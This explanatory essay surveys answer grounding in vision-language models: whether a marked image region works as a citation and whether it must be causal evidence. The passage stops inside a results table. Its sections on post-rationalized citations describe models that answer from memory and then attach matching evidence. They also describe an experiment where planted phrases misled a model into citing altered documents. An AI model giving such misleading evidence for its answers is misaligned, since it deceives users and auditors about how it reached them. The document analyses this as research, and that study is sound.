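# Pointing to the image region behind a vision-language model's answer so that users can check it

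## Background: citations in text and regions in images

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. One common task is visual question answering, in which a person supplies a photograph, a medical scan or a page of a document and asks a free-form question about it, and the model answers in words. Some of these models can also mark the region of the image that supports the answer, often with a box. Researchers call this answer grounding. Because the region shows readers where to look, many researchers treat it as the visual counterpart of the citations that text-based chatbots attach to their sentences.

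### How a model gets from an image to an answer

*Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a vision-language model, which has three parts. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes its contents. A connection module converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, which are words and word fragments. The language model passes the image vectors and the question's tokens through its layers as one sequence and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs a likely token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

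*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compared eleven open models with different designs. For example, Fuyu has no vision encoder and takes in raw image patches, while Llama 3.2 passes the image to the language model separately from the token sequence. All eleven models answer with a series of probable words, and how probable each word is depends on the image, the wording of the question, and general knowledge from training.

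What an image shows can differ from what a model expects. One of Vankadaru and DuTell's pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. Pirates in pictures usually have parrots, so a model may well answer "parrot", which reads as smoothly as the correct answer. The test used only pictures for which the model gave the expected answer when it had no image. With the image, the model favored the answer that matched the picture in 64 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the expected answer in the rest.

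Sometimes the model's view of the image is too coarse. In one example from *BaseRSI* (2026), a model given a drawing of a five-legged wolf as 84 image tokens, 36 of them on the legs, answers "four" in all ten runs. Given the same drawing as 2,124 tokens, 910 of them on the legs, it answers "five". Closed commercial models made the same mistake in 18 of 21 runs, and only the three runs with GPT-6.1 Terra gave five. One drawing is weak evidence, but it suggests that newer models still have the problem reported in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), where models counted the legs correctly on about 2 percent of such altered animals.

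A model can also answer correctly without using the image. Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2022), in *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People*, give the example of a green banana. A model that has seen many questions about bananas may answer "yellow" whatever the picture shows, and that answer is correct whenever the banana happens to be yellow.

Estimates of how well vision-language models can answer without the image vary widely. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models from 2025 on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. In the same study, a small text-only model trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark outscored radiologists. But when *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) withheld the images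 from six open models on a different set of questions, accuracy fell to between 1 and 9 percent. The two studies used different models, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the image adds from 1 to 77 percentage points of accuracy. A user who has only the answer can't tell whether their question needed the image.

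When the image does decide the answer, a small part of it often has most of the effect. Vankadaru and DuTell turned the surprising object in each picture gray and measured how far the model moved toward the expected answer. In ten of the eleven models, this had more effect than graying everything else, and graying an equally large area elsewhere did almost nothing. Regions are appealing in large part because one spot often settles the question, and a person could look at it.

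### What citation means for text

For text-only models, citation has a fairly settled meaning. The model writes a statement and names a source passage, and the citation is correct if the passage supports the statement.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite, an early example of a system that answers a question with a claim and a verbatim quote from a web page. Human raters decided whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. To count as support, the quote had to convince the rater that the whole answer was true, without any extra information. GopherCite's answers passed both tests on 80 percent of a selection of factual questions and on 67 percent of questions that called for an explanation.

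Menick and colleagues were frank about what this leaves out. A claim with good support can still be false, because the source may be wrong or the quote misleading. Nor does the quote have to be the reason for the claim. GopherCite produced the claim first and the quote second, which in probabilities looks like this:

P(answer, quote | question, sources) = P(answer | question, sources) × P(quote | answer, question, sources)

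The sources were part of the input from the start, so the quoted passage may well have shaped the claim. But the training rewarded agreement between claim and quote and did not check whether one had led to the other. The quote was supporting evidence, meaning content that lets a reader confirm or reject the answer. It may or may not have been causal evidence, meaning content the answer depended on, so that changing it would change the answer. The same distinction applies to images. Faithfulness is the degree to which the displayed evidence is causal.

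Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned the support test into an automatic benchmark, ALCE. Each statement in an answer may cite up to three passages of 100 words, a length they chose partly because people can check it easily. A separate model judges whether the cited passages together entail the statement, meaning that the statement follows from them, and returns 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Citation recall is the average of these scores over all statements. Citation precision penalizes irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support it just as well without that passage.

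On a set of why-and-how questions, even the best models of the time did not fully support about half of their answers. Another ALCE result is more relevant to images. On a set of factual questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6 percent when it could use the passages while writing. When it answered from memory and a retrieval tool attached the best-matching passage afterwards, recall fell to 26.7 percent, although the answers were nearly as accurate.

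*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with links. For the frontier models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent led to a page that supported the specific claim. A reader who checks only that the page is on the right topic will miss this failure. The equivalent in an image would be a box around roughly the right object that doesn't show what the answer claims.

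### What a region is, and how researchers score one

Research on text citation has mostly ignored images. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers and found that 96 percent of them cite text. Its classification includes boxes on images, alongside sentences and table cells, but very few papers use them. Answer grounding developed in computer vision instead, with its own datasets and its own definition of a correct answer.

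A region can take several forms. A box needs only a few coordinates, so it is easy for people to draw and for a model to write out as text. An outline follows the object's shape. A pixel mask labels every pixel as in or out. *Tell Me the Evidence?* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry that produced a mask with each answer and won that year's VizWiz answer-grounding contest. A heatmap gives each part of the image a weight instead of labeling it in or out. These weights often come from the network's attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to a later computation.

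Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built a model that justifies its answers with a heatmap. Given a picture of a hot dog and the question "Is this a healthy meal?", it answers "no", writes a short reason and highlights the hot dog. To score such heatmaps, they created VQA-X, a dataset for which people marked the regions that best justify an answer. An earlier dataset, VQA-HAT, had recorded which parts of a blurred picture people chose to uncover. Park and colleagues thought this was the wrong thing to collect, because someone looking for the name of a restaurant may first look at several other buildings, which are no evidence of the name.

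Two years later, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced EST-VQA in *On the General Value of Evidence, and Bilingual Scene-Text Visual Question Answering*. The dataset has 28,062 questions in English and Chinese about text in photographs, each with a box around the words that contain the answer. A correct answer counts only if the model's box is also good enough. Wang and colleagues argued that a model with the right answer and the right region had probably reasoned correctly. In the same year, Han, Huang and Han (2020), in *Finding the Evidence*, trained a model to predict the box along with the answer, and offered the box as evidence that the answer came from the image and not from learned statistical patterns. Both papers infer from a correctly placed box that the model used what is in it, but that inference needs its own evidence.

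Wang and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU) to decide whether a box was good enough, with the usual pass mark of 0.5. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they don't overlap.

Take two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them shifted sideways by 50. They share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000. The IoU is 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33, so the box fails, although a reader would still find the spot. (A shift of 33 pixels would just pass.)

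IoU measures how closely a box matches an annotator's box in both size and position, which is related to whether a person can check the answer but not the same. If the reference box surrounds one line of a six-line paragraph and the model's box surrounds the whole paragraph, the IoU is about 0.17, even though the model's box contains everything the reader needs. A box over the left four-fifths of a price scores 0.8 but may cut off the last digit.

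Annotators also differ in how much of an image they outline as evidence for an answer. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected more than 31,000 questions that blind people asked about their own phone photographs for *VizWiz Grand Challenge*. To build the VizWiz answer-grounding dataset, Chen and colleagues kept 9,998 of these questions, each with an answer that most of the crowd agreed on and a single region to support it. Two crowdworkers outlined the evidence for each answer. Where the outlines differed, one typically lay inside the other, so the researchers kept the larger. Such differences in size lower IoU sharply even when annotators agree on the location.

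The definition behind this dataset is also ambiguous, in a way that recurs throughout the subject. The crowdworkers had a question, an answer and a picture, and they outlined whatever would lead a person to that answer. Chen and colleagues describe the outlined region as the one "used to arrive at the answer", which sounds as if the region caused a model's answer. A model that scores well on these outlines can find supporting evidence, but it may have based its own answer on something else.

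From 2024 the work moved to documents, where pointers help readers more. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) traces this work and connects it to GopherCite and ALCE. Some systems, such as DLaVA, box the answer's words on the page. Others, such as VISA, box the content that supports the answer, which may not include the answer's words. The documents can be long. In the dataset Liu and colleagues use, the median length is 34 pages and the maximum is 182. An answer may depend on a table on one page and a paragraph on another, so the model returns a list of page numbers and boxes. Each box should surround one layout element (a paragraph, table, figure or caption). This output closely resembles an ALCE statement with its list of passages, so it is natural to call each region a citation.

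People disagree about whether an image region should be called a citation. Some hold that it is one, and does its job, if a reader can use it to confirm or reject the answer, regardless of how the model produced that answer. Others hold that a region misleads the reader unless it shows what the model used. Skeptics of both views doubt that pointing to a region helps people judge answers at all, since a sensible-looking box can make a wrong answer more convincing.

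## The case for treating a region as a citation

People who argue for treating a region as a citation say that it makes an answer easier to check. Suppose a model reads a 40-page contract and answers that the penalty for late payment is 2 percent. With only the answer, a reader who doubts the figure must search the contract for the clause, which is the job they gave the model. If the model also marks the clause, they can go straight to it. Developers of text-based systems already accept that answers should come with sources, and supporters of region citations want the same standard for answers about images, which are no easier to trust.

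Liu and colleagues start from the premise that in finance, law and medicine, an answer is useful only if someone can verify it, so the model has to point to the regions that support it. Phukan and colleagues at Adobe Research pair citation for text with answer grounding for images, because both give users evidence for what a model says. In their demonstration, a user selects some words of the answer and clicks a button, and boxes appear on the image.

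Researchers who work on documents make the link more explicitly. In *VISA*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued that chatbots that cite retrieved documents by number put a "heavy cognitive burden" on users, who still have to find the evidence in a long document. Citing a passage would help, but developers would have to build software to match the passage to its place in the original, and highlighting it there requires control over how the document is displayed, which PDFs don't always allow. VISA avoids both problems by working on screenshots. Given a question and some page images, it returns an answer, the identifier of one document, and the corners of a box on that document.

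Two benchmarks from 2026 also treat a region as a citation. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) name the text benchmark ALCE as a forerunner and say that in high-stakes fields every conclusion must be traceable to a specific region. In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) call answer grounding a "natural extension" of text citation and "more intuitive and rapidly verifiable".

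### What a check costs

Researchers have measured how much time precise pointers save when people check text citations. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) timed annotators as they checked whether citations supported machine-written text. One system cited entire documents, while the other first selected short spans from the sources, then wrote each sentence from them and cited those spans. With the short spans, checking time fell from 47 seconds to 22 for summaries and from 59 seconds to 35 for long answers to questions.

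For the long answers, checking time fell by 41 percent, a large saving but much smaller than the reduction in reading. The cited text behind each sentence shrank from about 2,150 tokens to 48. People probably spend much of the remaining time understanding the sentence and deciding whether the evidence supports it, and a better pointer can't shorten that.

Short citations can also cut off something the reader needs. In the summaries, annotators found 80 percent of sentences fully supported by the short spans, against 89 percent with entire documents. For the long answers, the short spans did better, at 94 against 88 percent. About 42 percent of the sentences without full support had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. As Slobodkin and colleagues point out, a reader can always fall back on the full document. A box drawn on a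 page also lets the reader check the surrounding lines, which a cropped picture of the region would remove.

An invented example shows how the saving depends on the quality of the regions. A document has 40 pages and a reader needs 20 seconds to scan each one, so a full search takes 800 seconds. Looking at a marked region takes 10. When the region is wrong, the reader notices and searches the whole document after all. The expected time in seconds is

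10 + (share of regions that are wrong) × 800

If 20 percent of regions are wrong, this comes to 170 seconds. If 80 percent are wrong, it comes to 650, which is still less than 800. On these numbers a region stops saving time only when it is wrong almost 99 percent of the time. (A reader who stops searching on finding the evidence would cover about half the document on average. That roughly halves the long times and leaves the comparison much the same.)

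This calculation makes even a poor system look worth having, but it assumes that the reader notices every wrong region. Time saved is a good measure of a citation only if readers reject wrong regions. If 20 percent of regions are wrong and the reader misses half of those, the expected time drops to 90 seconds, but one answer in ten passes as checked although the reader has never seen its evidence.

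Pointing to a region saves users time mainly when the source is a long document, a large scan or a crowded image. A forty-page document is realistic, since the PDFs in CiteVQA average 40.6 pages. But most people can look over an ordinary photograph in a few seconds, so a box on it saves them little time. And the blind people who took the VizWiz photographs can't check an answer by looking at a region.

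### From passage to region

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact account of text citation, which helps test how far the analogy with image regions holds. A system produces a statement s and points to some parts P of a body of sources. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

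The statement has to be complete enough to judge. In one of their examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Raters judge what the reply means in the conversation, which is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Answers about images are often even shorter. "77" is a claim only when read with the question "What is the temperature set to?" A long answer may contain several claims that each need their own evidence, so it is useful to let users select the words they doubt, as Phukan and colleagues do.

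The image takes the place of the body of sources. Rashkin and colleagues list web pages and a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them) as possible sources, and add that "other examples are no doubt possible". The definition doesn't require the source to be text, so it could be one photograph or several hundred page images.

When an answer cites part of an image, a region takes the place of a text passage. Passages have natural boundaries, such as the start and end of a paragraph, but freely drawn regions don't, and annotators disagree about their size even on documents. In the ViDoRe V3 dataset, the average overlap between annotators' boxes was an IoU of only 0.50. For this reason, Ma and colleagues built CiteVQA from layout elements, which a program detects nearly the same way each time it runs. These elements give a page a natural unit of citation, much like ALCE's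 100-word passages, but a photograph of a kitchen, for example, has no such unit.

Finally, the reader looks at the region, as they would read a cited passage, and judges whether it supports the answer. This may take some work, as it does with text. The passage about Harrison gives a date of birth and the month of the album's release, so the reader has to subtract one from the other. Similarly, a reader checking a chart may have to compare two bars.

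Under this mapping, a region belongs to an answer, not to a question. Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2023), in *VQA Therapy*, took questions to which people had given at least two different valid answers and had crowdworkers outline the evidence for each answer separately. When asked what is above a cooktop, some people said "cabinets" and others said "hood". Both answers are right, but a box around the hood doesn't support "cabinets".

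Of the 5,825 questions in the final dataset, 15.7 percent had answers that referred to different regions. The share was 22 percent for photographs taken by blind people and 7 percent for VQAv2, a dataset of internet pictures with questions written by crowdworkers. Chen and colleagues used a strict threshold, counting two regions as different unless their IoU was above 0.9. The regions were completely separate in only about a tenth of the questions with differing regions, and they partly overlapped in most of the others. So if a model points to the region for the other answer, the reader will usually still look close to the right spot. However, a benchmark that accepts just one reference region will mark some good citations as wrong.

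### Citing an image and citing a place in it

A system can also cite an entire image and leave the reader to find the relevant part. In *MAVIS*, Song, Park and Kim (2026) tested how well models do this. They collected Reddit posts that asked about an uploaded photograph, for example "what's this metal gear assembly for?", and treated long comments as answers. They dropped every question that any of four language models could answer without the photograph, which left about 157,000 question-and-answer pairs. For 1,000 of these, annotators confirmed which facts in the answer were relevant and which documents supported them.

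In this test, a model receives the photograph and the question, writes a search query, and gets back five documents, which are text passages, images, or a mixture, depending on the condition. It then writes a long answer with document numbers after its sentences, much as a text chatbot does. Another model, GPT-4.1, rates how well the cited documents support each sentence, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. A score from 0 to 100 combines citation recall and precision, which are defined much as in ALCE. GPT-4.1's ratings matched those of human annotators fairly closely, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 for the two components.

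Across four models, the combined score ranged from 66.7 to 79.1 when all the documents were text, and from 17.0 to 53.1 when all of them were images. When the two were mixed, the average support that cited images gave fell from 46.9 to 26.8 percent, while the figure for text fell only from 75.2 to 71.9 percent. The models also used fewer of the images they had retrieved.

Song and colleagues think that the models, knowing the question, often made up what an image showed to give a plausible answer. As evidence for this, support from images in the mixed condition rose from 26.8 to 56.0 percent when the models first described each document without seeing the question or the user's photograph. The models are about two years old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Still, the gap between text and images is a reason for readers to check image citations more carefully than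 text citations.

A numbered citation is a poor way to let users check an answer drawn from an image. Readers can read a cited paragraph, but if the number leads to a technical diagram with a dozen labeled parts, they have to guess which part the answer refers to, and may find something that seems to fit. A box would mark one place, so an invented reading should be easier to catch. CiteVQA (Ma et al.) makes the same distinction when it describes MAVIS as offering "no spatial localization" within the documents it cites.

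Finer citations don't create support where there is none. *From Scenes to Elements* (2026) measured whether models could trace their sentences to individual elements visible in a scene. Even in the best configuration, over half of the sentences had no supporting element.

### Where the analogy strains

Most regions in a document contain words, so users can check an answer against them as they would against a quoted sentence such as "the penalty is 2 percent." About 70 percent of the key evidence in CiteVQA is text and another 22 percent is tables, while images make up 7 percent. A region without words, such as a patch of gray on an X-ray, is less like a quoted passage because somebody has to interpret it before it can support or contradict an answer.

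For photographs and scans, defenders can reply that text also needs interpretation. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The passage supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a reader who can add and who knows which films belong to the trilogy. This reply works for a picture of a dog but is much weaker for a chest X-ray shown to a patient, because their definition relies on an ordinary reader, who can't say what a shadow on a lung means. Whether a region works as a citation therefore depends on who is looking, more than it does with most text.

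A region can count as a citation even when the user supplied the image, as is often the case. Unlike citing a web page, marking part of the user's own photograph adds no new source, but text citation doesn't require one either. Rashkin and colleagues apply their test to summaries of an article and descriptions of a table, where the source is part of the task from the start. Their test, like the one for GopherCite's quotes, takes the source as given and is about whether it supports the statement, so a region can meet it in full.

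A web citation also lets users judge whether the source deserves trust, which a box around an image region does not. Users have less need for this check with their own photographs, since they usually know where those came from, but they do need it when a system retrieves images from the web, as in MAVIS.

The hardest cases are answers that no single region can support, including some that depend on the whole scene. For example, VQA Therapy includes the question "Where is the man?", and one valid answer is "park". The evidence for that answer is most of the picture. A box around everything would be accurate, but it would save the reader no time, like a citation to an entire document.

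An answer that depends on counting has to cite many regions. Chen and colleagues had crowdworkers skip any answer that would take more than one outline, such as the answer to "How much money is there?" for a picture of several coins. In principle, a model can simply return several boxes, as ALCE lets a statement cite several passages. With a box around every coin, the reader could add up the marked coins and then look for any that the model had missed, though this would still mean a quick search of the whole image.

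Claims that something is absent are harder to cite. If a model says that a room has no fire extinguisher, there is nothing to put a box around. Text has the same problem, since no passage supports the claim that a contract never mentions arbitration. The analogy between regions and citations still holds, but readers lose the benefit of a citation because they have to search the whole image or document.

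*Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) describes a system that addresses part of this problem. It decides whether an image supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the image contradicts the claim, the system boxes what is there instead. For example, if the claim is that a jacket is red, it might box a blue jacket. If the image does neither, the system draws no box because "no region can be localised". This is the right choice, provided users understand that a missing box means the image neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

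Other answers rest partly on knowledge that isn't in the image. *Visual Grounding for Object Questions* (Everaert, Liu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) studied questions that shoppers might ask about a product, such as how comfortable a pair of earbuds is. For such a question, a region can at best show something that helps a person reach the answer, such as the soft silicone tips, rather than the answer itself.

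The language model Claude rewrote questions from the VizWiz answer-grounding data, and the outlines that people had drawn were kept. For example, "What kind of candies are these?" became a question about whether the candies would suit someone with a nut allergy. The outline stayed around the words "pecan clusters", which had answered the old question and were now evidence for the answer to the new one. On 312 such pairs, the best earlier model's average intersection over union (IoU) with the outline fell from 0.52 on the old questions to 0.37 on the new ones. The images and the correct regions were the same, so the drop must come from the extra step between question and evidence.

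Readers also have to take that extra step, which is easier in some cases than in others. Most people know that pecans are nuts, so for them the box is enough to answer the allergy question. In another example, the question is whether a seasoning suits a low-sodium diet, and the region is the brand name "Mrs Dash". This helps only readers who know the brand for its salt-free seasonings. Anyone else needs a second citation, to a text about the brand. The citation analogy can therefore still apply when an answer depends on outside knowledge, but the region then supports only one premise of the answer, and the system should state the other.

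A region can also be in the right place without supporting the answer. One question in the dataset is how much noise a pair of earmuffs blocks. The region is on the earmuffs, but no noise rating is visible there. Everaert and colleagues sorted their examples by the quality of the evidence and labeled 34 to 39 percent of those in each part of the data "related, no visual evidence". They acknowledge that it is unclear what should count as valid evidence, such as whether a picture that conveys a product's size only by comparison with other objects is good enough.

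The document benchmarks mostly avoid these difficulties by leaving such questions out. For DocAttriBench, De Grandis and colleagues discarded answers with evidence in several places, answers that appear more than once on the page, and answers the page doesn't support. CiteVQA allows several pieces of evidence per question, 2.57 on average, but Ma and colleagues kept a question only if hiding a single element made a strong model fail. If a report gives a figure in both a table and a paragraph, the model can still read it when either one is hidden, so the question may be dropped, even though a reader would consider that figure especially well supported. These filters make scoring cleaner, but they also mean that the benchmarks test region citations mainly on the questions that suit them best.

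## The case that the region must show what the model used

Benchmarks for region citations check whether the answer and the box are correct, but a model can get both right without using what is in the box. Many researchers in interpretability, the study of how models produce their outputs, consider this a serious flaw. Suppose a user photographs a thermostat and asks what temperature it is set to. The model answers "72" without using the picture, because many thermostats are set to 72, and then draws a box around the display. If the display happens to read 72, both the answer and the box are correct. The user now knows the temperature but not whether the model can read a thermostat, and the box wrongly suggests that it read this one.

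### Supporting evidence and causal evidence

A region is supporting evidence if a reader can use it to confirm the answer, regardless of how the model works. Showing that a region is causal evidence requires testing the model by changing only that region and checking whether the answer changes. Because a model assigns probabilities to its answers, an answer can depend on a region to different degrees. If changing one region lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and changing another lowers it only to 0.8, the first region is more faithful.

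A region can be one kind of evidence without being the other. If the model guesses "72" correctly, the thermostat's display supports the answer but didn't cause it. If the model instead took "72" from a sticker on the wall, the sticker is causal evidence, but it doesn't show what the thermostat is set to.

For text, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that led the model to produce it. If a different model wrote the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it, but the contributing sources could be quite different.

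Worledge and colleagues define a training source's contribution by comparing the model with a copy trained without that source. In their example, a model answers that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers. A training document contributed to that answer if the copy would say "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would say "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing.

An image region is part of the model's input, so showing what the model used means finding which parts of the input led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studied this for text. If a passage led to a statement, removing the passage should make the statement much less probable. If the model wrote the statement from memory, the method should return no passage.

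This kind of attribution is especially useful when the model is wrong. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, if a model misreads a fact, a search for supporting sources may find nothing because nothing supports the mistake, while a search for causes finds the passage that the model misread. Similarly, if a model mistakes a 7 for a 1 in a photograph of a price tag, a box around that digit would let the user see the error.

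*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) makes a similar distinction for visual question answering. It proposes a metric that requires a model both to identify the objects that matter to the question and to rely on them for its answer.

### Citations added after the fact

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues applied the causal requirement to chatbots that retrieve and cite documents. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that matched, which they call post-rationalization. The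 output is the same either way. A model that only matches words could just as easily cite a document about Berlin's nightlife.

They tested for this with Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They first collected its cited answers to real search questions. Then they took short phrases that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted them without context into other documents. When the model answered again with the altered documents in its input, the new answer repeated the phrase in 63 to 70 percent of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if it was a random one, 57 percent if the model had earlier rated it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55 percent if the model had earlier cited it for something else.

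The 57 percent is the highest rate at which a planted phrase misled one model, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A phrase pasted into a relevant document might also have some real influence on the answer, so the 12 percent for random documents is less ambiguous. The model is more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a model can attach citations by matching words, and a model that draws boxes could do the same by finding the part of the image that best fits an answer it already has.

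Wallat and colleagues think a model that answers from memory should say so or leave out the citation. In the thermostat example, that would mean showing no box.

### Does the user need to know?

One objection is that a user who can confirm the answer doesn't need to know how the model reached it. Someone who opens a contract at the marked clause and reads "2 percent" has confirmed the answer, even if the model guessed. Worledge and colleagues largely agree. They list question answering and fact checking as uses that need only corroborative sources, while debugging a model and checking whether it has memorized its training data need both kinds.

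I think the reply works for a single answer that the user can check and does check. It fails in at least three situations.

An auditor wants to know whether to trust the model on cases nobody has checked. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 500 old X-rays, and the model gets most of them right and draws sensible boxes. If the answers came from patterns in the questions rather than from the X-rays, the results are a poor guide to how the model will do on new patients. The auditor can't detect this from boxes that only mark supporting evidence, because each box would look just as good either way.

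Repeated use turns ordinary users into auditors. Imagine an accountant who asks a model for the payment terms on each invoice. Nearly all suppliers allow 30 days, and the model always answers "30 days" and boxes the right line. After checking twenty answers, the accountant stops looking. Then a new supplier allows 14 days. The box would still have exposed the mistake, but nobody reads it any more. (A good track record is evidence even when nobody knows how the model works, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Knowing what the model used helps to tell when they don't.)

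Finally, some users can't judge the answer from the region. Wallat and colleagues point out that in law and medicine, checking a citation can take a detailed understanding of the source. A patient who can't read a chest X-ray may take a box on it as a sign that the model examined the lung carefully. Causal evidence that the model used the region doesn't fix this, since a model can use the right shadow and misinterpret it. But it can expose some bad reasons that even a patient would recognize, such as a diagnosis that depends on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan.

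The two demands also work well together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected a statement to be less likely to be accurate if the passages that led to it don't support it, and they found that showing a model those passages helped it check its own statements. A user could check an answer about an image in the same way if the system could find the region the answer depended on.

### Attention and gradient heatmaps

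Developers can ask the model to write out the coordinates of a box, but the model generates that box like the rest of its output, so it may not show what the model used. To find that out, researchers compute a region from the model's internal workings or from how its output changes when the image is altered. Attention maps, the logit lens and the method of Phukan and colleagues measure similarity or correlation. Gradients and masking measure how much the output depends on the input, using tiny changes for gradients and large ones for masking.

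Attention weights set how much each token takes in from the others at each layer. They are the easiest to get, since the model computes them anyway. *Look Twice* (Morini, Sarto and colleagues, 2026) turned these weights into a box as follows.

1. Find the words in the question that name the object. For "What color are the undersides of this female butterfly's wings?", these are "female butterfly".
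2. For each image patch, average the attention that these words pay to it, over several layers and all attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention within a layer).
3. Set the score to zero for patches that are attention sinks, meaning that they attract a lot of attention whatever they show.
4. Arrange the scores as a grid, which gives the heatmap, and scale them to add up to 1.
5. Put the center of the box at the weighted average position, and make the box wider or taller the more the scores spread out in that direction.

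The third step is needed because patches of empty background can otherwise dominate the map. Morini and colleagues identify sinks by unusually high values in a few fixed positions of the patch's vector. The token at the start of every text has unusually high values in the same positions.

The fifth step can go wrong if the evidence is in two places. If half the attention falls on column 2 of the grid and half on column 10, the average is column 6, which may contain nothing of interest. The standard deviation is 4 columns, so a box that extends one standard deviation each way covers columns 2 to 10.

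Morini and colleagues mark the box in the input before the model writes its full answer, to help the model. Together with similar highlighting of retrieved text, this raised the average accuracy of each of the ten models they tested by 3.1 to 12.5 percentage points, so the maps often point somewhere useful. But each map comes from the words of the question and is complete before the answer exists, so it would be the same whatever the model answered.

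Researchers can also take attention from the answer's own tokens, but even then a large weight means only that a patch contributed a lot to one step of the computation. Later steps may cancel that contribution or not use it, so the weight doesn't show that the answer would have been different without the patch.

Gradient maps come closer to measuring dependence. A gradient is the rate at which the answer's probability changes as part of the input changes slightly. One of the baselines in *ContextCite* scores each passage by the size of this gradient, and Grad-CAM, a common method for images, combines gradients with the network's own feature maps. But gradients only describe the effect of tiny changes. When a model is almost certain of its answer, a tiny change to any patch barely changes the probability, even if the model could not answer without that patch.

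*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) reports that earlier experiments found methods that alter the input to be more faithful measures of what a model relies on than attention or Grad-CAM.

### The logit lens

Researchers can also make a heatmap by translating each patch's vector into words. At its last layer, a language model multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix, a large table of numbers, to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from a middle layer. If "dog" scores high for an image patch, the patch probably shows a dog. To find a region for an answer, researchers score every patch for the answer's words.

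This works fairly well for objects, but Phukan and colleagues showed that it fails when the answer is about an object's attributes or its relation to something else. If a model says a ball is blue, researchers can use the logit lens to check whether the image contains blue, but not whether the blue belongs to the ball or to the sky, because the matrix has a single fixed entry for "blue", whatever the word refers to. In one of their examples, a model wrongly says that a person's hair is green, and the answer passes the logit lens check because the jacket is green.

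For relations, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate, there may be no patch that looks like "left". Longer answers are also a problem because the model splits a street name like "Melrose Ave." into several tokens, and the separate pieces match the sign less well than the whole name would.

### Matching the answer to the patches

Phukan and colleagues replaced the fixed entries with the vectors that the model's middle layers compute for the answer's tokens. In those layers, the vector for "blue" already contains information from the rest of the sequence, including the question about the ball.

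1. Average the middle-layer vectors of the answer's tokens, to get one vector for the whole answer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector of each patch. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Turn the scores into a region, either by keeping the patches above some threshold or by searching for the best box.

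The search averages the vectors inside every possible rectangle of patches and picks the rectangle whose average is most similar to the answer. A grid of 24 by 24 patches has 90,000 rectangles, but comparing vectors takes little compute, and the model doesn't have to run again.

The map for a word changes with its context. In a picture of two boys, when the question is what the younger boy is holding, the map for the answer "ball" highlights his hand as well as other patches. The map for the same answer is different when the question is about the older boy.

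Phukan and colleagues first used the similarity scores to detect wrong answers. If no patch is similar to the answer, the answer is probably wrong, so they used the highest patch score as a measure of confidence. They tested this on 250 questions of each type and compared it with the logit lens and with the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, as mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking scores well above 0, so the first column is the baseline.

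| Question type | Random | Logit lens | Answer's probability | Middle-layer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
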